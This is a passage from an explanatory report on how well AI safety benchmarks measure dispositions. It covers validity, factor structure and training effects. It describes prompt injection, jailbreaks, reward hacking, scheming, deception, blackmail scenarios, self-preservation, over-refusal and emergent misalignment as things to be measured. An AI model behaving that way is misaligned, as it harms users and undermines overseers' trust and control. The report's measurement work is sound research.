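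Adjusted scores, like the remainders in a test for redundancy, are also less reliable than raw scores. If a raw score has a reliability of 0.85 and correlates at 0.72 with a precisely measured capability, the adjusted score's reliability is (0.85 − 0.72²)/(1 − 0.72²), or 0.69.

### What to report

Anyone publishing a safety score should give both the raw and adjusted scores and name the capability measure used for the adjustment. The raw score describes how the model behaved in the test. The adjusted score is the raw score minus the score predicted from capability, and it shows whether that behaviour is unusual for a model that capable. Adding or removing models from the comparison changes the prediction and shifts the adjusted score's zero point, so readers also need to know which models were included.

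A report on an invented model might look like this:

| Item | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Raw score | Refused 88% of harmful requests |
| Adjusted score | 3 points above prediction; the typical gap is 6 points |
| Capability measure | First principal component of 12 named benchmarks, including agent tasks |
| Correlation with capability | 0.72 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.84, treating models as independent) |
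| Comparison group | 40 named chat models from nine developers |

A customer can use the 88% directly. A developer has much weaker evidence that a new safety method worked, because a gap of 3 points is well within the usual range. Testing the same model with and without the method would be more informative.

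## Checking whether benchmarks that share a label agree

Even a score that still differs between models after adjustment for capability can be mislabeled. Psychologists call it a jingle error when different things share a name, and a jangle error when one thing has several names. It would be a jingle error if one test of "honesty" measured whether a model admits ignorance and another measured whether it keeps promises. "Power" and "need for power" in Romero and colleagues' battery would have been a jangle error if the two had always risen and fallen together. A developer misled by a jingle error may replace one test with another and unknowingly change the ranking of models, while one misled by a jangle error counts the same property twice.

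Correlations can reveal both errors. Tests of the same property should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more with each other than with tests of different properties (discriminant validity). But two tests can also agree because they share a format or a grader.

### Separating a trait from the method

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. The trait is what the test aims to measure, and the method is everything about the test that could also appear in a test of something else. To separate the two, they proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. This invented matrix covers two dispositions, each measured by a multiple-choice test and by a judge model that grades conversations. Reliabilities are in parentheses.

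| | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Self-preservation, multiple choice | Sycophancy, judge | Self-preservation, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, multiple choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Self-preservation, multiple choice | 0.32 | (0.80) | | |
| Sycophancy, judge | 0.48 | 0.12 | (0.85) | |
| Self-preservation, judge | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.58 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions, of which only the first concerns convergent validity:

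1. Tests of one trait by different methods should have a correlation clearly above zero. Here it is 0.48 for both dispositions.
2. That correlation should be higher than those between tests with neither trait nor method in common, which are 0.12.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. The 0.48 is above the 0.32 for the multiple-choice tests but below the 0.58 for the judged ones.
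4. The traits should show the same pattern of relations whichever methods are used. Checking this takes at least three traits.

The numbers come from a simple model in which each score is the sum of a disposition part, a method part and noise. The disposition has a loading of 0.8 on the multiple-choice tests and 0.6 on the judged ones, the method has loadings of 0.4 and 0.7, and the two dispositions have a true correlation of 0.25. A multiple-choice test and a judged test of the same disposition correlate at 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. If they measure different dispositions, they correlate at 0.48 × 0.25, or 0.12. The two judged tests correlate at 0.6² × 0.25 + 0.7², or 0.58, and 0.49 of that comes from the judge. A researcher who had only the judged tests would think the dispositions were closely related. With both methods, the researcher can divide 0.12 by 0.48 to recover the true 0.25, provided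 that the two methods are unrelated. A ratio close to 1 would suggest a jangle error. If the 0.48 fell to nearly zero although both tests were reliable, a jingle error would be likely.

Real matrices often look worse than this one. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske re-examined, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but rated courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy on a word-association test. Their classic example of a jangle error is social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, and at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used different kinds of task. The data did not support treating social intelligence as a separate dimension.

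They also treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. When two attempts to measure the same trait agree, the agreement shows reliability if the methods are very similar and validity if they are very different. Two halves of one benchmark use very similar methods, so even close agreement between them is little evidence of validity.

Later psychologists fitted latent factor models to such matrices to estimate the trait and method parts directly. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that these models often fail to converge and that researchers disagree about how to specify them. The paper proposes returning to Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, but applying them to correlations between latent factors instead of between raw scores.

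A few AI researchers have used the comparisons too. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) tested language models that play users with assigned personalities, measuring six traits in three ways. Of 360 tests, 99% met the first condition, 79% the second and 71% the third, but only 68% met all three. So in nearly a third of the tests, two measures of a trait agreed but may not have measured that trait in particular. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity did worst, as expected, since psychologists usually class both as parts of openness.

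### Comparing 56 benchmarks by label

Published benchmarks rarely form such a grid because nobody designed them to measure the same traits by the same methods. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, worked around this by sorting 56 benchmarks into 11 groups, seven for safety concepts and four for capabilities. They ran 53 models on every benchmark and compared the average rank correlation within groups with the average between groups.

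Safety benchmarks in the same group often correlated only weakly with each other, which is the pattern a jingle error would produce. Capability benchmarks often correlated as strongly across groups as within them. That could reflect a jangle error, but a strong general dimension would produce the same pattern even if reasoning and knowledge were distinct in other ways.

The safety result depends on how Desai and colleagues assigned the labels. They gave the label "safety detection" to both a benchmark of "safety discrimination capabilities" and one described as a "content safety dataset". When two such benchmarks disagree, the reason may be that the label is too broad, rather than that either benchmark's creators made a mistake.

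They also tested whether particular benchmarks belonged under another label. For each one, they calculated its average correlation with the benchmarks in the proposed group, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with those in its current group. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This fits the high correlation with capability that Ren and colleagues found for BBQ's disambiguated questions. The mislabeling matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

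### Four benchmarks of agent safety

Agent safety is an even broader label. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour and ran 12 models on four of them. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target. These are the results for five of the models, where higher scores are less safe:

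| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, and the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which adds up each model's ranks across the benchmarks and compares the spread of the totals with the largest spread possible. W is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models in the same order, and it averages 0.25 for four unrelated benchmarks. For the 11 models with complete data, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so the benchmarks agreed no more than random rankings would.

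InjecAgent could contribute almost nothing to this figure, because ten of the 11 models scored zero on it. The other three benchmarks don't agree either. Their published scores give a W of about 0.19, while three random rankings would average 0.33. But 11 models are too few to rule out moderate correlations between particular benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that the risks are independent.

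Most of this disagreement is between benchmarks of different risks. The exception is AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which are both meant to measure resistance to prompt injection. Every AgentDojo attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while no InjecAgent attack did. Li and colleagues regard the 100% attack success rate on AgentDojo as real vulnerability, partly because the models ranked similarly across four of its simulated workplaces. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, that agreement is closer to reliability than to validity. A scoring fault that affected all the workplaces would also produce it.

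### One score standing in for another

Wang and colleagues asked whether a developer could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another to rank models. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, and five of them on AgentDojo. In R-Judge, unlike the others, the model only judges what other agents did.

The three benchmarks with enough models to compare ranked the models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all three, but in R-Judge it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless. GPT-4.1-nano was the best at resisting injected instructions in InjecAgent but scored below average on AgentHarm. The rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Between R-Judge and AgentHarm, it changed from −0.64 among seven models to +0.02 among 18. The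 random choice of questions can't explain much of the disagreement, because each benchmark had a split-half reliability of at least 0.96.

R-Judge's ranking also depends on its metric. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. The F1 is then 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), the 0.690 that beat five real models. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini, which correctly labeled 97% of the harmless records safe, scored 0.702, barely above the constant answer. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on harmless and unsafe records, gives the constant answer 0.5.

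Wang and her co-authors then compared the benchmarks with three outside tests. One combines 50 harmful requests with three published jailbreak prompts. The others are their blackmail and leaking scenarios and the ordinary customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench. These are the correlations after adjustment for MMLU and GPQA, with higher scores always better or safer:

| Benchmark | Jailbreaks | Blackmail and leaks | Ordinary tasks |
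|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.72 | 0.13 | −0.23 |
| InjecAgent | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| R-Judge (harmless records recognised) | −0.11 | 0.37 | −0.09 |

Only the 0.72 correlation, between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, was significant. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so this is the agreement that convergent validity requires. Seven language models that saw only neutral descriptions of the tests all put these two in the same category, "harm blocking", though the researchers had written the categories after seeing the results. AgentHarm scores were also uncorrelated with refusing harmless requests (−0.01), so a general habit of refusal is less likely to explain the correlation.

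The evidence for discriminant validity is weaker. AgentHarm's correlation with the jailbreak test was 0.59 higher than its correlation with the blackmail test, but the interval for that difference, from resampling by developer, ran from 0.00 to 1.10. The 0.72 correlation also leaves out two models without a valid AgentHarm result. Including them could have put it anywhere from 0.46 to 0.78, depending on their scores.

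R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm can each be valid despite this disagreement, because validity depends on what someone wants to conclude from a score. A model can be good at recognising unsafe conduct and still carry out a harmful task. R-Judge might therefore be a sound way to choose a model that monitors other agents, and AgentHarm a sound way to choose one that the public will use. The results do, however, rule out treating any one of the three as a measure of agent safety in general. Disagreement is more troubling between tests with the same specific target, such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent, but Wang and colleagues tested only five models, too few to check that pair.

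### What sycophancy tests have in common

Definitions of sycophancy differ enough to produce a jingle error. Dictionaries define it as insincere flattery to gain an advantage. An influential definition in AI research is a tendency to match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, while Cheng and colleagues define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image. Mytsyk and colleagues measured sycophancy by counting changed answers. A model that praises a user's essay lavishly but corrects every factual error is sycophantic by the dictionary definition but not by the belief-matching one. A model that curtly abandons a correct answer to agree with the user fits the belief-matching definition but not the dictionary one.

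Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, tried to find out what belongs together. They wrote 30 statements covering nine possible facets and had people read a conversation and rate how well each statement described the chatbot. After two rounds with 291 people each, they had reduced the list to eight statements in three groups:

- Uncritical agreement: the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, did not disagree and did not question assumptions.
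- Obsequiousness: it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement: it was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to engage.

In a third sample of 295 people, a model with these three latent factors fitted far better than one with a single factor, though its RMSEA of 0.11 was still too high. The researchers dropped statements about authenticity because these had caused estimation problems, so the final scale contains nothing about insincerity, which is central to the dictionary definitions.

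These factors describe differences in people's ratings of conversations, and they may not describe differences among AI models. Testing whether models that agree too readily also flatter too much would require scores for many models. In the second and third samples, the chatbots were also instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. Agreement and flattery had a correlation of 0.61 in the second sample and 0.49 in the third, but the instruction to do both would have made them correlate even if they were unrelated in ordinary chatbots.

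Excitement may not belong under the label. It correlated less with the other two components (0.26 to 0.37) than with perceived empathy (0.45 in both samples). People also trusted excited chatbots more and obsequious ones less, so a total score that adds the two can stay the same while users' trust rises or falls.

In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) propose breaking sycophancy down differently, into personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. They wrote pairs of prompts that call for a high or low level of a trait, then averaged the difference in a model's internal activity across 200 pairs to get a direction that represents the trait. If sycophancy is a mixture of traits, combining certain directions should make a model more sycophantic. One suggested combination is flexibility plus sentimentality minus inquisitiveness,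 and other combinations would correspond to other kinds of sycophancy. Two benchmarks could then disagree because each measures a different combination.

The first results come from four small models and cover only how similar the directions are. Sycophancy was closest to extraversion, but it also resembled honesty-humility, even though psychologists describe people low in that trait as flatterers. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty may explain the resemblance. Similar wording across the sets of prompts could also explain it, and the team plans to reduce this problem by using more varied prompts. They also plan to test the recipes by adding and removing the directions, which would provide much stronger evidence than similarity.

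### Agreement that comes from a shared method

When people rate someone on several qualities, a good overall impression tends to raise all the ratings. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Campbell and Fiske cite an early example, a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices.

Judge models may also have a halo effect. Rehani and colleagues had three language models apply the sycophancy scale to all 838 conversations. The models easily told the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones, which the researchers took as evidence that automated raters can replace people. But on excitement, rated from 1 to 5, the language models scored the flattering chatbots 1.9 to 2.2 points higher than the challenging ones, while people scored them only about 0.4 points higher. The people had read only a small selection of the conversations, so a fair test would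 have both groups rate the same ones. One possible explanation for the difference is that the models formed a single impression of sycophancy and marked every statement accordingly. If so, one judge's scores for three properties would agree even where the properties themselves did not.

Judges can also miss the property they are supposed to grade. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured the invariance and sensitivity of seven judge models. Invariance is the share of irrelevant edits, such as format changes, after which a judge keeps its verdict. Sensitivity is the share of relevant edits after which it changes its verdict. A judge that always gives the same answer has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, so consistency alone is not evidence that a judge works.

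Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, such as from one river basin to all basins, and others strengthened it by deleting a word like "may". Three people checked which edits made a claim go further. Average invariance was 0.945, but average sensitivity was only 0.319. Making a quantifier stronger changed 44.5% of verdicts, and removing a hedge changed 21.0%. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope than to strength.

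These figures are for scientific claims and may not hold for sycophancy or self-preservation, but the same problem applies to any property. If two benchmarks use judges that miss the same bad behaviour, the resulting agreement between their scores will look like convergent validity.

Comparing judges with human labels doesn't always solve this. Chen and colleagues found that simple rules based only on surface features, such as length, could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels for pairs of replies in five public datasets, where guessing would get about 50%. Part of a judge's agreement with those labels could therefore come from following the same features.

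The easiest check is to have another judge grade the same replies. This matters for the 0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test because both use OpenAI judges. Wang and colleagues had Gemini regrade the jailbreak replies, and its scores correlated at 0.98 with the originals. When they replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini, the correlation between the two tests fell only from 0.72 to 0.67. A quirk of OpenAI's judges is therefore unlikely to explain most of the agreement. Errors that Gemini and OpenAI's judges share could still contribute, and finding them would take human graders or a fixed record of what the agent did.

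Some researchers also bar judges from rating models from their own provider, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did. This prevents judges from favouring those models, but it does not remove their blind spots. Different judges also end up grading different models, so a strict judge can lower the scores of the models it rates.

Using a different judge does not remove correlations that come from the questions. Desai and colleagues found cases in which benchmarks with the same design, such as the same answer format, correlated more strongly than benchmarks of the same concept. Similar scenarios can have the same effect. If two self-preservation tests can both be solved as puzzles, models that are good at puzzles will score high on both. Scores could also agree if one language model wrote all the scenarios and some of the tested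 models recognised its style as a sign that they were being tested.

In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose treating paraphrases, translations and assigned roles as different methods in Campbell and Fiske's sense. If a model's answers shift when the questions are translated but not when they are paraphrased, the instability comes from the translation, not a general trait of the model. They restrict the idea to tasks where meaning changes gradually, because one altered character in code or arithmetic can make an answer wrong.

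A team measuring two new dispositions could vary both the scenarios and the judge with modest effort. Two language models would each write a set of scenarios for each disposition, and every tested model would respond to all four sets. Two judges from different companies would then grade every reply, giving eight scores per model. The most informative correlations would be between scores for the same disposition that share neither a scenario writer nor a judge.

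## Whether measured dispositions are one property or several

If two tests of sycophancy still agree after researchers change the judge and scenarios, they probably measure the same disposition. Sycophancy, deception and resistance to correction might also be parts of one broader property, which some researchers call alignment. If they are, a few tests would predict a model's results on all the others, and a benchmark for one more disposition would add little. Three studies from 2026 looked for such a property with the latent factor methods that researchers use on capabilities. One found a single strong dimension, one found a weak one, and one found three.

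### Three studies and three answers

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, deception, privacy protection and power seeking, and many put the model under growing pressure. In one, a user wants help with an investor pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model points this out, the user replies that WeWork and Uber lost money too, then mentions raising $2 million for an earlier company. Claude Opus 4.5 graded every conversation from 1 to 5.

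Petrova and Burden found an average correlation of 0.54 between behaviours. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. Avoiding strategic deception loaded most strongly on the first component (0.96). Avoiding deliberate underperformance loaded at only 0.23, perhaps because nearly every model scored close to the maximum, leaving little but noise to correlate. Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment is a unified construct, comparable to general intelligence in people. They suggest that evaluators could use a few behaviours as proxies for the rest, and that training on one may improve others.

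Parallel analysis kept only one component, but it has trouble detecting a second dimension beside a very large first one. The first component accounted for 22.3 of the 37 units of variance. The second had an eigenvalue of 2.9, below the roughly 4 expected from random data of this shape. Differences between developers hint at more than one dimension, but only weakly, since there are just three or four models per company. Anthropic's models did best on safety (4.77) and worst on robustness to adversarial prompts (3.92), whereas OpenAI's did best on robustness (4.43) and worst on honesty (3.90).

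General capability accounts for part of the pattern. The general alignment score correlates at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 19 models, so capability explains about half of the score's variance. If a behaviour has a typical loading of 0.78 on the general score and is related to capability only through that score, its correlation with capability is 0.78 × 0.72, or 0.56. Controlling for capability would then lower the average correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.33. This rough estimate suggests that capability is far from the whole explanation.

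*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, reports much less agreement. They scored 13 of the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 public and internal evaluations of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), deception, sycophancy, factual accuracy and other behaviour. The average rank correlation between evaluations was 0.107. When they shuffled the scores, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the agreement is weak but probably not due to chance. The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data.

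They then adjusted every score for capability, measured by tests of science, mathematics and coding. The first component's share barely changed (28.8%), but the average correlation fell to 0.063. For each evaluation, the researchers also calculated a general score from the other 32 and checked how well it predicted results on that evaluation. The average rank correlation was 0.288 before the adjustment and 0.165 after it. Even the higher figure corresponds to only about 8% of the variance in ranks, so a model's general score is a weak predictor of its result on one more evaluation.

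Some pairs correlated much more strongly. A composite of beneficial traits that the team had built for training correlated at 0.85 with an internal test of factual accuracy and at 0.84 with DeceptionBench, a public test of deceptive behaviour. With 13 independent models, a correlation must reach about 0.76 to pass a Bonferroni correction for 32 comparisons, so these two are probably not due to chance. Yet EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both test reward hacking, did not correlate strongly with each other. Jagadeesh and colleagues interpret these results together as evidence that shared tendencies partly drive scores on different evaluations, and they limit the claim to this set of models.

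In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used the most models. They examined eight published safety benchmarks with 5,067 usable questions, and 134 models had complete scores. For each benchmark, they estimated a model's level from its answers to individual questions, using the same curve that Epoch AI uses for whole benchmarks. They then looked for latent factors in the 134 models' levels on the eight benchmarks.

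One latent factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted very badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two explained 69%, and the CFI was 0.88, still below the usual cutoff of 0.95. Three explained 77% and raised the CFI to 0.97. The team named them as follows:

- Refusal strictness: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which all reward refusing harmful requests, are at one end. OR-Bench-Hard is at the other end because it rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.
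- Truthfulness: TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should decline.
- Contextual harm: AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, which covers health questions.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other and at −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but moderately related to contextual harm (0.65). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that the eight benchmarks do not measure a single safety property and recommend that evaluators report separate scores.

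The evidence for the third factor is weaker than for the first two. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. When the researchers fitted models directly to the answers, adding a second dimension improved predictions for unseen models more than twice as much as adding a third. The two contextual harm benchmarks are also the only ones in the set graded by searching for particular strings of text, so their shared scoring method could have produced the factor. The team treats "at least two" as the robust result and warns that the factor names only summarise which benchmarks go together. The name "truthfulness" needs particular care because Do-Not-Answer was built to test refusals.

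| | Petrova and Burden | Jagadeesh and colleagues | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 24 | 13 | 134 |
| Developers | 9 | 1 | Many |
| Measures | 37 behaviours | 33 evaluations | 8 benchmarks |
| Grading | One judge model | Varies by evaluation | Varies by benchmark |
| Average correlation | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Share explained by one dimension | 60% | 28% | 47% |

### Why a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98 proves little

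Petrova and Burden also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978 and take it to mean that their 37 behaviours "reliably measure a common construct". Alpha is a standard measure of how consistent the parts of a test are. For K standardised scores with an average correlation of r̄,

α = K r̄ / (1 + (K − 1) r̄).

The Spearman–Brown formula, extended from two halves of a test to K parts with an average correlation of r, gives an alpha of Kr/(1 + (K − 1)r). For 37 behaviours with an average correlation of 0.54, alpha is 19.98/20.44, or 0.98. But alpha rises with the number of parts, even when they have little in common. OpenAI's 33 evaluations have an average correlation of 0.107, so a typical pair shares about 1% of its variance. Their alpha is still 3.53/4.42, or 0.80, which psychologists usually consider good.

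Alpha can be high even when the behaviours measure two unrelated properties. Suppose that 18 of the 37 behaviours measure one property and 19 measure another, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group and zero between the groups. The average correlation is then 0.39 and alpha is 0.96.

Alpha estimates how closely the average of these 37 scores would match the average of another 37 of the same kind. This is useful for a leaderboard, because a high alpha means that a model's overall rank would change little with a new selection of similar behaviours. Alpha provides no evidence about how many properties go into the average.

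### Where the disagreement comes from

The choice of models could explain much of the gap between 0.54 and 0.107. Petrova and Burden compared models from developers that differ greatly in how much safety training they do, and the models' average scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66. OpenAI's models probably differ much less. Two that appear in both studies, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, are 0.25 points apart on Petrova and Burden's scale.

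A narrower range lowers correlations. If the average correlation is 0.54, we can treat 54% of each behaviour's variance as general and 46% as specific. Suppose the standard deviation of the general part is only a third as large among one company's models, while the specific parts vary just as much. The general variance falls to 0.54/9, or 0.06, and the correlation to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.46), or 0.12. The two studies' results could therefore reflect the same underlying structure, but nobody has measured how much narrower OpenAI's range is.

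Shared methods probably raised the 0.54 as well. One pipeline produced most of Petrova and Burden's scenarios, and in many of them the user keeps pressuring the model. A model that holds its position under pressure would score well on sycophancy, manipulation and privacy, even if it were no more honest than other models without that pressure.

The use of a single judge, Claude, is another possible cause. Each conversation tests one behaviour, so the judge could not carry an impression from one rating to another. But if it prefers a careful tone, a model that writes carefully will score higher on all 37 behaviours. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro regraded about 450 conversations, and their scores correlated with Claude's at 0.77 and 0.72. They also rated Claude models higher than the others by about as much as Claude did, so favouritism by Claude is unlikely to explain that gap. All three judges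 could still prefer the same tone. People's scores correlated with Claude's at 0.84, but people and Claude rarely agreed on which faults a reply contained (an F1 of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). Claude may therefore be judging overall quality better than it judges the named behaviour.

Studies that combine benchmarks from many teams find weaker agreement. Among 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.22 between agent-safety benchmarks. When they used rank correlations, parallel analysis retained no factors, and they declined to infer a general safety factor. Desai and colleagues analyzed answers to individual questions and found that, for capability benchmarks with the same label, one shared trait predicted models' answers about as well as a separate trait for each benchmark, while for safety benchmarks with the same label, separate traits predicted better. However,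 differences in format and grading can make two measures of one disposition look distinct, so these studies may underestimate how much the benchmarks have in common.

The choice of behaviours matters too, because some desirable behaviours conflict. A model that refused every request would get full marks on HarmBench and zero on OR-Bench-Hard. Petrova and Burden's list of 37 has no separate measure of refusing harmless requests, although replies also had to be helpful to get the top grade. The list contains near-duplicates, such as "privacy" and "privacy protection", but too few to account for an average correlation of 0.54.

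Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that a single benchmark scored in the opposite direction can lower an average correlation. The average among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18, but it rises to 0.78 if OR-Bench-Hard is reversed so that a high score means refusing more. A low average correlation can therefore hide a strong shared dimension when benchmarks reward opposite ends of it. OpenAI's evaluations may also include opposing benchmarks, since some reward declining to answer and others reward a useful answer.

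Reversing a benchmark's scoring doesn't change the share of variance the first component explains, so we can't tell from that share whether a higher score on the component is better. Training models to score higher on the refusal dimension, for example, would make them safer with dangerous requests but less helpful with ordinary ones.

Refusal may have more than one dimension. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports that three dimensions describe answers to HarmBench better than one does. They correspond to standard requests, requests with added context, and copyright. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. The first eigenvalue for MultiJail was more than seven times the second, which the study interprets as evidence of one shared refusal mechanism for different kinds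 of harm. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, the ratio was only 3.3. These results are compatible if models treat most dangerous topics alike but treat copyright differently.

### Training a model to behave better

Dispositions, like capabilities, may be correlated across models only because developers work on them all together. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that this could explain their result. Researchers can test this explanation by training a model on some behaviours and seeing whether others change.

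Jagadeesh and colleagues ran such an experiment. They wrote descriptions of 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model generate conversations that test these traits in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. In an engineering conversation, a cautious model might recommend installing a risky firmware update in stages. They then trained a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies, with these conversations making up 5% of the data. They gave a baseline model the same amount of training on standard data alone.

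The new model scored higher than the baseline on 44 of the 53 evaluations that the team had not used for training, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 30 improvements and three declines were significant.

The training covered 15 traits and 12 domains, so it may have touched on much of what the evaluations test. The researchers therefore trained another model in which the special 5% contained only health conversations, and tested it on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It improved on 17 of them, 14 significantly, and got significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This result can't come from developers training for everything at once, because the rewards that differed between the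 two models concerned only health.

Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly when the researchers rewarded the beneficial traits, but none did when they kept the same multi-domain conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead. The conversations alone therefore did not explain the improvements.

### More refusals and more capability

A model can also do better on many safety tests by refusing more often. On the alignment evaluations, the model trained on all 12 domains refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

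To find out how much this mattered, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models on requests that both had answered. The trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 14 of these gains were significant. The researchers conclude that refusals don't explain the improvement. But seven of the 20 evaluations measure traits from the training, and these had an average gain of 0.20. The average for the other 13 was only 0.06, and it varied widely:

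| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trained model | Gain where both answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to correction (trained trait) | 5.9% | 10.0% | +0.202 |
| Avoiding reward hacking in impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Not encouraging emotional reliance | 7.0% | 40.0% | +0.126 |
| Avoiding deceptive use of tools | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Not scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
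| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

Refusals can't explain the result for impossible coding tasks, because they became rarer there. For scheming and for deception in reasoning, there was almost no gain on requests that both models answered, so any overall improvement probably came from refusals. This comparison is imperfect because it leaves out requests that only the trained model refused. The baseline may have behaved worst on those requests, and refusing some of them would have been the right response.

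The trained model also scored 4.7 points higher than the baseline on difficult science questions and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering benchmark. The researchers present this as evidence that the training did not harm capability. The higher scores also mean that some of the gains on alignment evaluations could come from greater competence, particularly on tests of medical knowledge or factual accuracy.

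### When narrow bad training spreads

The effects of harmful training can spread in the same way. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, after training on thousands of examples of insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that training on bad advice had the same effect. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Copies trained on correct advice in the same subjects did not become misaligned.

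The team also used a sparse autoencoder to look for a cause inside the model. They found a "toxic persona" feature, which was most active in text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. This is stronger evidence for a shared cause than any correlation between scores, because the researchers changed the feature directly and several kinds of behaviour changed as a result.

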